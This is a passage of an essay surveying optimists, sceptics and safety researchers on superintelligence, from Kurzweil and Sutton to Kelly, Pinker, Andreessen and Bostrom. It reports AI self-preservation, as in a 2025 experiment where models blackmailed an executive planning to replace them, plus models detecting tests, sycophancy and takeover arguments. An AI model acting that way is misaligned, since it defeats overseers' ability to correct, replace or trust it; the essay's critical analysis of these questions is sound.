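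Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has popularised this side of the argument under the name "abundance". He and the journalist Steven Kotler introduced it in their 2012 book *Abundance*, which argued that scarcity often results from not yet having the right technology. Their favourite example was aluminium, which was once a precious metal and is now used as kitchen foil. Their fourth book together, *We Are As Gods: A Survival Guide for the Age of Abundance*, came out in 2026.

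Diamandis writes as a promoter. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, an issue of his newsletter Metatrends, he offers readers who buy a hundred copies of the new book a seat at a five-hour conversation with Kurzweil. He repeats Kurzweil's own estimate that 86 percent of his forecasts came true, which outsiders dispute. One question he proposes for the conversation is how to make sure AGI is aligned with human flourishing "rather than indifferent to it", so he is aware of the safety researchers' worry, but he ends with "Let's see how fast we can go." Even if there is abundance, whether most people get a share depends on who owns the machines, and nobody may get one if the machines don't do as their owners ask.

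### How Kurzweil deals with the danger

Kurzweil has never called superintelligence harmless. In 2005 he described the Singularity as neither utopian nor dystopian, and wrote that it would amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. His reasons for expecting a good outcome have changed little since then, but he now concedes more about the dangers.

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil expected AI to share human values mainly because people would merge with it. He wrote that AI would be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", and so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He also thought that an open free-market system would give AI human values more reliably than secretive government programmes would. He saw no engineering solution to hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way round a lesser one's precautions.

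Kurzweil returned to the subject for TIME in 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten civilisation. He wrote that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people, unlike in films, where one or two groups fight over it. He took comfort from Steven Pinker's evidence that violence had fallen enormously over the centuries. He also drew on the example of biotechnology. In 1975 scientists had met at Asilomar in California to agree on safeguards for research that combines DNA from different organisms, and there had been no serious accident in the 39 years since. He argued that AI researchers could agree on safeguards too, and that they had time to do so if human-level AI was due in 2029.

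By 2024 Kurzweil gave different reasons for claiming that AI will be "us". He argued that AI would reflect human values because it was growing out of an economy that people run, and because every step towards superintelligence has to find buyers. He hoped that many people would share the powers of AI. He recalled that when he was young, most people around him had assumed nuclear war was almost inevitable, yet humanity had held back from it.

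In the same essay, Kurzweil concedes several points that a safety researcher might make. He writes that people will not fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, much as the best human player could not entirely follow a far stronger Go program. He sees a growing risk that AI systems will tell people what they want to hear, and he recommends research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to get a system to report everything relevant that it knows. He argues that military powers have strong reasons to race for superintelligence because it could decide a war, and that they may neglect alignment as they race. He also doubts that human control will mean much once people's own thoughts depend on machines.

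These concessions weaken the hopeful arguments more than he acknowledges. Buyers reward a system for the behaviour they can see, and he has just said that they will not be able to see how it makes decisions. Buyers also include armies that want a decisive weapon. The merger would come too late to help with the first human-level machines, since he expects those in 2029 and brain–computer links only in the following decade.

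The nuclear precedent is better, because it shows that rivals with terrible weapons can refrain from using them for decades. But bombs don't make plans of their own, and the few states that have them have worked hard to keep them from everyone else rather than share them widely.

### Hibbard's criticism and the Asilomar principles

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had made the point about nuclear weapons when the first book came out. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, admires the book but is puzzled that its section on dangers has scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but none for AI, which Kurzweil discusses only briefly some twenty pages later. Hibbard answers the claim that AI will be us by asking, "But which of us?" He says the rich and powerful will get it first. If nobody regulates it, he expects gaps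 in intelligence between people to grow wider than today's gap between people and their pets, while people keep all their competitive instincts.

Hibbard also noticed that Kurzweil did not trust openness in every case. That same month, Kurzweil and Bill Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard asked why, if secrecy was right for a virus, an open market was right for something more dangerous.

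He also objects to the claim that no technical strategy can work. He agrees that a greater intelligence can get around a lesser one's safeguards, but argues that it will do so only if it wants to, so the designers' task is to build one that does not want to. He put this to Kurzweil in *Two questions for Ray Kurzweil* and suggested an AI that values human happiness more than its own freedom.

Kurzweil's later writing has moved towards his critic on this point. In the 2024 essay, he urges people to make AI systems "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing", which assumes that technical work can do some good. He also welcomes the European Union's AI Act and other early regulation, though he expects mistakes. He still expresses a hope about who will get the technology first, without proposing a way to bring it about. Hibbard's remedy also has difficulties, since an AI could make people happy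 by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, as Bostrom imagines in his book.

For a time it seemed the two sides might agree on a programme. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers, company leaders and others back to Asilomar, where they produced 23 principles. Kurzweil and Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent safety researchers, both attended and signed. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under principle 18, there should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and under principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only for "the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

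Futurists and safety researchers could both sign the principles because the principles state aims without setting dates or providing any means of enforcement. Kurzweil thinks principles 7 and 8, on explaining failures and judicial decisions, influenced the promises that leading companies made to the White House in July 2023 and President Biden's executive order later that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kurzweil's remarks about military incentives suggest that the aims of principles 18 and 23 would be hard to meet.

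### Whether the person who merges survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to merging with machines. In a passage that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints, she grants for the sake of argument that microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness without extinguishing it, but argues that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you. People who enhance themselves radically might end their own lives without knowing it, and nobody around them would know either, because the new person would remember being the old one.

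Kurzweil replies in the prologue to the 2005 book, where he calls himself a "patternist". He writes that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks but their pattern continues, and he considers himself to be that pattern. If he is right, a person could survive having their neurons replaced with chips, just as people survive the ordinary replacement of their particles.

This is a good answer to the worry that a person is made of particular matter, but a weaker one to Schneider, who worries about the pattern. A mind that grows a millionfold has not kept its pattern, so Kurzweil has to say that it changes gradually enough to remain the same person, as a baby does in becoming an adult. He may be right, but no experiment could settle the matter, since both a survivor and a replacement would report that the operation had succeeded.

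In the same *Fortune* article, Kurzweil says that going to greater frontiers is the whole point of humans, and that people define themselves by expanding how they think. This addresses whether the result would still be human, but not Schneider's question of whether it would still be the same person as the patient.

### Machines as humanity's heirs

Other futurists see no need for people to join the machines that succeed them. The best-known image of this view comes from the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He argued that intelligent robots would be humanity's descendants, inheriting its culture instead of its genes, and would eventually outgrow humanity as children outgrow their parents. Parents do not usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them. Moravec also described how individuals could join the machines, by having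 a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer layer by layer, but his hopes for the future did not depend on this.

Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, expected a war over the same prospect. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that "Cosmists", who want to build godlike artificial intellects, would fight "Terrans", who would rather kill than risk the machines wiping out humanity, and that billions would die. He still leaned towards the Cosmists. His book is useful mainly as a reminder that people might resist being replaced, which Moravec's family metaphor makes easy to forget.

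A quarrel between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk brought this view to wider notice. According to Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who was present, Page argued at a party that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over it. The story has reached the public mostly through Musk and his friends, so it is better evidence of what alarmed Musk than of exactly what Page believes.

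The fullest recent defence of succession comes from Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that it is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
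3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

He concludes from these four steps that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI. Patel accepted all four. The first is like Vinge's argument from competition and has the same gap, because states that disagree about most things have still agreed to limit some weapons. The fourth is plausible over a long period, though the most intelligent people have seldom been the most powerful.

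Sutton then gives a reason to be glad about the coming of designed minds. He counts it as the fourth great stage, after dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life. Animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. He says people do understand how a designed intelligence works, so they can change it deliberately, and later the AIs may design other AIs. He thinks people can choose whether to regard such minds as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

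Sutton's tone varies with the audience. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he calls the outcome an "unalloyed good", some decades off, but he conceded to Patel that outcomes could be bad as well as good. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) warns against centralised control of AI based on fear and recommends "decentralized cooperation" with both people and machines. He argued in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

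Patel questioned whether kinship with AI was reason enough to approve of its taking over. He said that Nazis were human too, yet anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls nations or atomic weapons, that humanity's record is poor, and that people should avoid feeling entitled to a future of their own design. Patel replied that discontent with the tsar was no reason to accept whatever the Bolsheviks planned. He suggested raising AI as people raise children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but without planning its whole life.

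Sutton and Patel moved closer to agreement on this point. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, and Patel thought not, but Sutton then said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called a very important point. This is hard to fit with the rest of his case, because in his four steps competition brings about succession whether or not anyone agrees to it. Calling succession inevitable also does not show that it is good, since each person's death is inevitable too, and Kurzweil has long objected to death.

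### Goertzel's answer to Bostrom

Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building AGI, makes a more technical argument for optimism. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) accepts most of the steps towards Bostrom's conclusion. He agrees that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely way to reach it, that its course will be hard to predict, and that it will probably drift away from its original goals. He partly agrees that its later goals will have little in common with human values, but he does not accept that it would then probably wipe people out.

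Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom treats what could happen as what would happen. The orthogonality thesis, for instance, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Goertzel replies that this is true only "in principle", just as the laws of thermodynamics permit a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. He is concerned with the minds people will actually build. A mind picked at random from all possible minds might well care nothing for humans, he argues, but the first AGIs won't be picked at random, because engineers will design them, teach them and work alongside them.

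Goertzel also doubts instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. He compares this to a dog assuming that all future super-dogs will care chiefly about meat and running around in fields. He adds that if powerful AIs competed, the winners might be those that did not mind becoming something quite different, since they could design their successors freely.

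Bostrom also worries that an AI might behave well while weak and turn on people once it is strong. Goertzel cannot rule this out but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He proposes that researchers look for such behaviour in experiments with AIs below human level. This was good advice, and safety researchers have since run many such experiments.

Goertzel's appeal to upbringing is his most persuasive point, and today's leading systems fit it in one respect, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But he has already granted that a self-improving mind will probably drift from its original goals, and if it does, a good upbringing tells us little about the goals it will end up with. His point about competition is no more comforting, because machines that care only about producing the most powerful successors have no obvious reason to spare people. His case is strongest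 as an objection to confident predictions of doom, and he says himself that the uncertainty sometimes disturbs him.

### What would make succession good

Some transhumanists and AI researchers now speak of a "worthy successor", an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly hand over control to it (Samuel, *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*). The term at least implies that a successor could be unworthy, and intelligence alone would not make one worthy.

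For succession to be good, the machines would have to be conscious or matter morally for some other reason. If they felt nothing, succession would amount to extinction, with nobody left to enjoy what the machines made. People have argued since the first computers about whether machines could meet this condition, and they still disagree. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam foresaw a problem of "the civil rights of robots" in 1964, while John Searle held in 1980 that a machine could appear to understand without understanding anything. In *Fortune*, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way.

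The machines' lives would also have to go well, because a civilisation of conscious minds could be miserable, and the machines would have to care about something worthwhile. In 1998 Yudkowsky trusted greater intelligence to discover what was worth caring about. Patel doubts that there are universal values. Anyone who shares that doubt cannot count on superior minds to find them, and has to hope that people can pass on their own values.

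Finally, if machines killed the several billion people already alive, it would be hard to call them humanity's rightful heirs, and their happiness would not obviously make up for the deaths. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary would rule this out. But machines kind enough to respect that condition would presumably be kind enough to live alongside humanity, so supporters of succession would still have to explain why people should give up their place at all.

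## Writers and investors who think the fear is misplaced

Kurzweil, Moravec and Sutton expect superintelligence and think it can turn out well. Other people think the fear of it is misplaced, for two different reasons. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the idea of superintelligence, or at least the version of it that frightens people. The investor Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationism movement expect AI to become enormously powerful and want it sooner. If Kelly is right, Andreessen overestimates AI as much as the safety researchers do.

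### Kelly's five assumptions

Kelly was the founding editor of *Wired* magazine and writes a blog, The Technium. In a 2017 essay there, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that the fear of a machine takeover depends on five assumptions for which he finds no evidence.

Kelly first disputes the claim that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate. He says intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he argues, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

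Safety researchers can accept all of this. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence roughly requires a mind to be better than people at every kind of thinking, and such a mind would be ahead however the kinds were weighted. Kelly therefore needs the stronger claim that no machine will outdo people at everything.

He makes that claim against the second assumption, that engineers will build a general-purpose intelligence. He thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, having evolved to keep one species alive. He also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to a specialised one at each task, much as a Swiss army knife is worse than a screwdriver at driving screws. But these trade-offs apply to designs of the same size and cost, and a large machine can beat a small one at everything. Recent results also count against his argument. In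 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised mathematics systems to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later its general-purpose language model reached the gold-medal standard.

The third assumption is that people can make human intelligence in silicon. In theory, any general computer can carry out any computation, but Kelly points out that this assumes unlimited time and memory. A real machine has to think fast enough to be useful, and he expects that only something like living brain tissue could think like a person at a person's speed. Growing such tissue would be expensive, and people can already produce human minds by having children. He may be right, but safety researchers' concerns do not depend on machines thinking as people do. Kelly calls AI "alien intelligence", and an alien mind seems less likely than a human one to have human values.

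Kelly disputes the fourth assumption, that intelligence can grow without limit. He says nothing else in physics is infinite, and asks why people could not already be at the maximum. A limit may exist, but it could be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is finite but about a million times the speed of an airliner.

Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was doubling at regular intervals, and they had none. Kurzweil told him that AI improves one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computation. Kelly concluded that the effort was growing exponentially but the intelligence was not. This was a fair reading in 2017, but it is out of date. In 2025 the research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Task length measures what systems can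 do, which is the kind of evidence Kelly had asked for, though it is not the same as intelligence.

Kelly admits that he could be wrong. He thinks a superhuman AI is possible but very unlikely, and he agrees that engineers should try to give AI values that match ours. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some attention but should not determine policy on everything else. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth and nobody has a similar record for new kinds of mind. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the University of Louisville, also objects to waiting on the grounds that superintelligence is far off. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that working out how to make AI safe may take longer than building it.

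Doubts about Kelly's essay also came from outside the safety field. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreed with him that the singularity was not imminent but found his arguments unconvincing. It said machines would almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually.

### Why thinking is not enough

The fifth assumption Kelly disputes is that a superintelligence would quickly solve humanity's main problems. He calls this belief "thinkism" and had criticized it in an earlier post, *Thinkism*. There he imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day.

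He argues that reading every paper on ageing will not show how a cell ages, because the necessary data do not yet exist. Someone has to run experiments, and cells and bodies take months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, so someone still has to check them against real observations.

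This is Kelly's best argument, and the history of protein folding shows its strength and its limits. *Thinkism* quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence cracks the folding problem in a few hours and then orders proteins by email. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did learn to predict the shapes of most proteins with high accuracy, and it now does in minutes what used to take a laboratory months. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. It has not cured ageing, and drugs still have to go through trials in patients.

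Thought alone achieves far more in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory. Genewein and colleagues, for example, list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations among AI's results of 2026. AI research is somewhere in between. Kelly is right that better minds will also need experiments, but in AI research these run on computers and don't depend on how fast cells divide. His argument therefore works well against claims of instant immortality but less well against claims of rapid progress in software.

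This argument also applies more to the benefits of superintelligence than to its dangers. A machine that cannot discover new physics by thinking could still break into computer networks, earn money and pay people to run its experiments. Safety researchers who expect slow progress in medicine can still fear a system that uses existing technology better than its opponents do.

### What Kelly thinks now

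Kelly has changed his emphasis since 2017. His February 2026 post *Three Modes of Cognition* divides human-like intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. He writes that AI's book-smartness already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans", so human book-smartness is evidently not the maximum possible. He says AI agents had not replaced human workers because AI's sense of the physical world was patchy and its continuous learning almost absent. A new employee learns from a correction, but a chatbot without a memory feature forgets it by the next conversation. A memory feature can carry the correction over, although the underlying network does not change.

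He is also less sure of the outcome. In *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, another post from 2026, he describes a scenario, not a prediction, in which AI keeps advancing but by 2029 nobody can say whether AGI is possible. In an essay quoted in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*, he concedes that deep learning "worked much better than anyone predicted".

Kelly still expects many minds instead of one. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, from August 2026, he imagines separate minds for proofs, robots, stories and the climate. In October, according to an automated feed of his blog (RSS Parrot's *The Technium*), he wrote that a world of mostly invisible AI was more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". Some researchers at Google now hold a similar view. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest AGI may arrive as societies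 of agents that can do more together than any single model. But they call this the next intelligence explosion. Having many minds does not rule out superintelligence, because a society of machines could outperform human society, as a single machine could.

Kelly is most critical of the debate's all-or-nothing tone. In an interview with the historian Nils Gilman, he said that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between, "which seems kind of silly to me". In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Gilman goes further and compares both expectations to political movements that promised a final judgement on earth. This likeness to religion may explain why the expectations appeal to people, but it has no bearing on whether they are true.

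Kelly has also begun drafting rules for robots. *A Catechism for Robots* (Kelly, 2026) tells them to heed people "to the extent they are doing good" and to challenge anyone who intends harm, including to the robot itself. A safety researcher would notice that such a robot decides for itself who is doing good, and may count being switched off as harm.

### Pinker on intelligence and domination

Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge and in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and argues that the goal comes from elsewhere. In his view, people want to dominate because they descend from competitive primates, and engineers have no reason to give a machine the same drive. He accuses the pessimists of projecting an alpha-male psychology onto computers, and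 jokes that women are already a highly intelligent form of life without it.

Safety researchers agree with his premise, which is essentially the orthogonality thesis. But in their view, a machine can be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake, as long as it pursues some goal competently and people are in the way. A chess program reliably takes its opponent's queen because that helps it win, not because it wishes to humiliate anyone. Instrumental convergence suggests that a machine might resist being switched off for a similar reason.

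One of the sceptics' standard objections that Yampolskiy lists is that drives for self-preservation must be "programmed in". Experiments have since cast doubt on this. In 2025 Anthropic gave leading models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them. Many of them tried to blackmail him, although nobody had told them to protect themselves. The result shows that such behaviour can appear without anyone intending it, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options. The models may have picked up the behaviour from human writing, in which case the primate drives Pinker describes reached them through the training data.

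Pinker also rejects stories in which a machine follows instructions too literally, for example by killing patients to cure cancer. He thinks these stories contradict themselves, because a system clever enough to do this would be clever enough to know what people meant. He says that weighing conflicting aims is part of intelligence. He also doubts that engineers would give a machine control of the world without testing it first.

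Pinker's first argument weakens this one, because if knowing something differs from wanting it, a machine can understand what people meant and still pursue something else. Testing would help if systems behaved the same way in tests as in use, but in 2025 developers reported that some models could detect when they were being tested. Pinker is more convincing when he argues against the crude idea of a machine that takes instructions too literally. Today's language models generally understand what a request means, so their failures are more likely to come from badly chosen goals than from misread words.

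Yampolskiy adds that a person could deliberately give a machine a destructive goal, and he thinks nothing could prevent this. Pinker's point about where goals come from doesn't help here, because the designer would supply the goal. But one malicious designer's machine would have to contend with everyone else's machines. Yampolskiy goes too far when he says this possibility makes denying the risk scientifically unsound.

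Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, objects that every doomsday story depends on a long series of events and fails if any one of them doesn't happen. Five steps that each have an 80 percent chance will all happen only about a third of the time. Yampolskiy replies that disaster can come by many routes. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would together give about a 40 percent chance of disaster. Neither calculation is informative until somebody can justify its numbers, and the routes are probably not independent, since one good method of control might block several at once.

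### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton University, made the most influential recent case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word "normal" had misled some readers, and that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

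*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society over decades because a new method has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in his slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers invent large language models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, a few people use those products to make simple apps, and eventually people reorganise how they use software. Each stage moves at its own pace, and the later ones depend on habits, training and law. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings around them.

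*AI as Normal Technology* also disputes the idea of superintelligence, calling it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor think writers about AI worry too much about intelligence and too little about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People have gained this power through tools and institutions without any change in their brains, and they can use AI to gain more. The essay predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness limit how well anyone can do these things.

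They would control AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, and limits on what a system can access. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They also doubt that any company would put an AI in charge of something important before it had proved reliable on smaller tasks. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark could mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is a normal technology, but might need entirely new institutions if it is not.

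Safety researchers reply that the first important user of an advanced AI may be the company that built it. A hospital needs years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can immediately use its own model to work on the next one. They add that a good record on small jobs is weak evidence if a system has reason to behave well until it gets a bigger job. Competition can also push companies to give AI systems responsibility before they have finished testing them, as Vinge argued in 1993.

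Narayanan now allows for an exception to the view that AI is an ordinary technology. In a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and machines. The exception covers the event that most worries safety researchers, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will keep behaving like an ordinary technology, and less about how such technologies spread.

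A 2026 post on the safety-minded forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish the post's author admits to sharing. But people can also enjoy believing that they live at the most important moment in history, so guessing at motives does little to show which side is right.

The philosopher Dan Williams draws a distinction that is more useful for judging the doubters' record. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he observes that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. Kelly's claims about direction have held up badly, since general-purpose systems kept improving and overtook specialised ones at tasks where he thought they could not win. The claims about speed have held up better. A proof produced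 by AI is evidence about invention, the first of Narayanan's stages, but it is weak evidence of how long hospitals, courts and factories will take to change.

### Andreessen's case for speed

Marc Andreessen believes AI will be powerful. He co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later a venture capital firm that holds stakes in many AI companies. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he starts from evidence that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work and have better health. He thinks AI can add to everyone's intelligence, so he expects a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster economic growth, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will make better decisions.

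Marc Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error. AI, he writes, is mathematics and code that people own and control. It did not evolve in a struggle for survival, so it has no desires, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The safety researchers' answer to Pinker applies here too. A guided missile has no desires either, but it is still dangerous to anyone in its path. Since Andreessen wrote, companies have begun selling AI agents that take a goal, make a plan and work around obstacles. These agents plainly pursue goals, which is enough for the safety researchers' argument, whether or not they want anything in the sense that people do.

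Andreessen also considers the fear a moral panic, like earlier panics about electric light, cars and radio. He grants that a moral panic can contain a real concern but thinks people always exaggerate it. Yudkowsky grew up with much the same view of history. The record is more mixed than either supposed. People who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol were right, so each technology has to be assessed separately.

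He asks a better question when he demands a testable hypothesis from those who predict disaster. In 2023 they had little to offer. Researchers have since built tests of whether AI systems deceive people, resist shutdown or help with weapons, and AI systems have failed some of them. The tests can show whether some of the expected warning signs appear, though not that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so it is no longer fair to say that those who predict disaster make no testable predictions.

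Much of the essay concerns motives. Andreessen likens his naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists to the sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers who both supported Prohibition in the United States. Yampolskiy makes the opposite accusation, comparing AI developers who play down the danger to tobacco companies that said cigarettes were safe. Both may be right about some individuals. Andreessen's firm stands to gain if governments leave AI alone, which is a reason to check his claims but not to reject them.

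In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which reads more like a creed than an argument. It claims that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. It names existential risk, trust and safety, and technology ethics among the ideas it opposes. Safety researchers accept that if AI will save lives, delaying it will mean some people die. They answer that one must compare those deaths with the deaths a badly controlled superintelligence would cause. The manifesto doesn't attempt this comparison, and Andreessen can leave it out only because he already puts the risk of extinction at practically nothing.

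### Effective accelerationism and the laws of physics

Beff Jezos, one of the manifesto's "patron saints", is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google. In 2022 Verdon and a few others founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter. The name is a parody of effective altruism, a charitable movement that had put a good deal of money into AI safety. Supporters of e/acc want AI development to go as fast as possible, with many competitors and little regulation. In their founding notes, they appeal to the "will of the universe", which they find in thermodynamics, and say they have no special attachment to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

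The physics comes partly from Jeremy England, who studies how lifelike order might arise in ordinary matter. He began with an established result about small systems in contact with surroundings at temperature T. If a system goes from state A to state B along some microscopic path and gives off heat Q, then

P(A → B) ÷ P(B → A) = e^(Q/kT)

where the two probabilities are those of the path and of its exact reversal, and k is Boltzmann's constant. When Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. Changes that give off a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. England suggested that matter with a steady supply of outside energy may, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing it. Verdon and his allies extend this to whole civilisations. They think the universe favours life that captures more and more energy, that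 intelligence and free markets help it to do so, and that people should therefore speed both up.

The extension is an analogy, not a result in physics. The equation compares a change with its own reversal, and it does not imply that a growing civilisation is more likely than a stagnant or extinct one. A nuclear war and a thriving economy would both obey the second law of thermodynamics. An earlier attempt to predict the future from a physical law of progress is also a reason for caution. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth in coal production in 1904. He later extended it to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

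Even if the physics were sound, it would not show what people should do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts alone don't imply what ought to be. An accelerationist needs a further premise, such as that people should help along whatever the universe tends towards. Hardly anyone accepts that premise in other cases. Bodies tend to decay, for example, but doctors don't try to speed this up, and Andreessen wants AI to slow it down.

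Facts about nature can still matter to a decision, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If physics made it impossible to slow AI down, there would be no point in trying. But then accelerationists would have no need to campaign either. If their efforts can change the pace, so can other people's, and they have to show that a faster pace would be better. They could argue that it would bring more knowledge, freedom and life, which people can weigh against the danger. Their case would then depend on whether the machines' growth would also be good for the people living alongside them, which can't be worked out from thermodynamics.

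Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an alternative called "d/acc" in November 2023. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for most technology but thinks AI deserves unusual care because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes people. The "d" stands mainly for defence, as Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that make attack easier.

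## Why safety researchers think superintelligence could be catastrophic

Buterin's plan to build defences first resembles a principle from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that society should hold back technologies that raise the risk of extinction and speed up those that lower it. Like most founders of AI safety, Bostrom did not want people to give up on superintelligence, which he thought might end poverty and disease. Burden records that the Singularity Institute first set out to build a superintelligence because of the enormous good it could do. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now want a worldwide ban, hope that life from Earth will eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", a passage Adler quotes in his review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Unlike the futurists, they think that people must first learn to control a superintelligence's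 goals and that nobody yet knows how.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom published the core of his case in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), two years before the book. Miles Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), summarised the rest.

1. Machines could come to exceed people greatly in almost every kind of thinking.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
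3. Agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources.
4. The first superintelligence might get so far ahead of its rivals that nobody could stop it.
5. Unless its designers had chosen its goals with great care, it would therefore probably pursue them in a way that was catastrophic for people.

Some people, such as Kelly, reject the argument at the outset because they doubt that superintelligence is coming. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, had similar doubts in 2015. Brundage quotes him as suspecting that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio thought the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. He has since become one of the best-known people warning of the danger.

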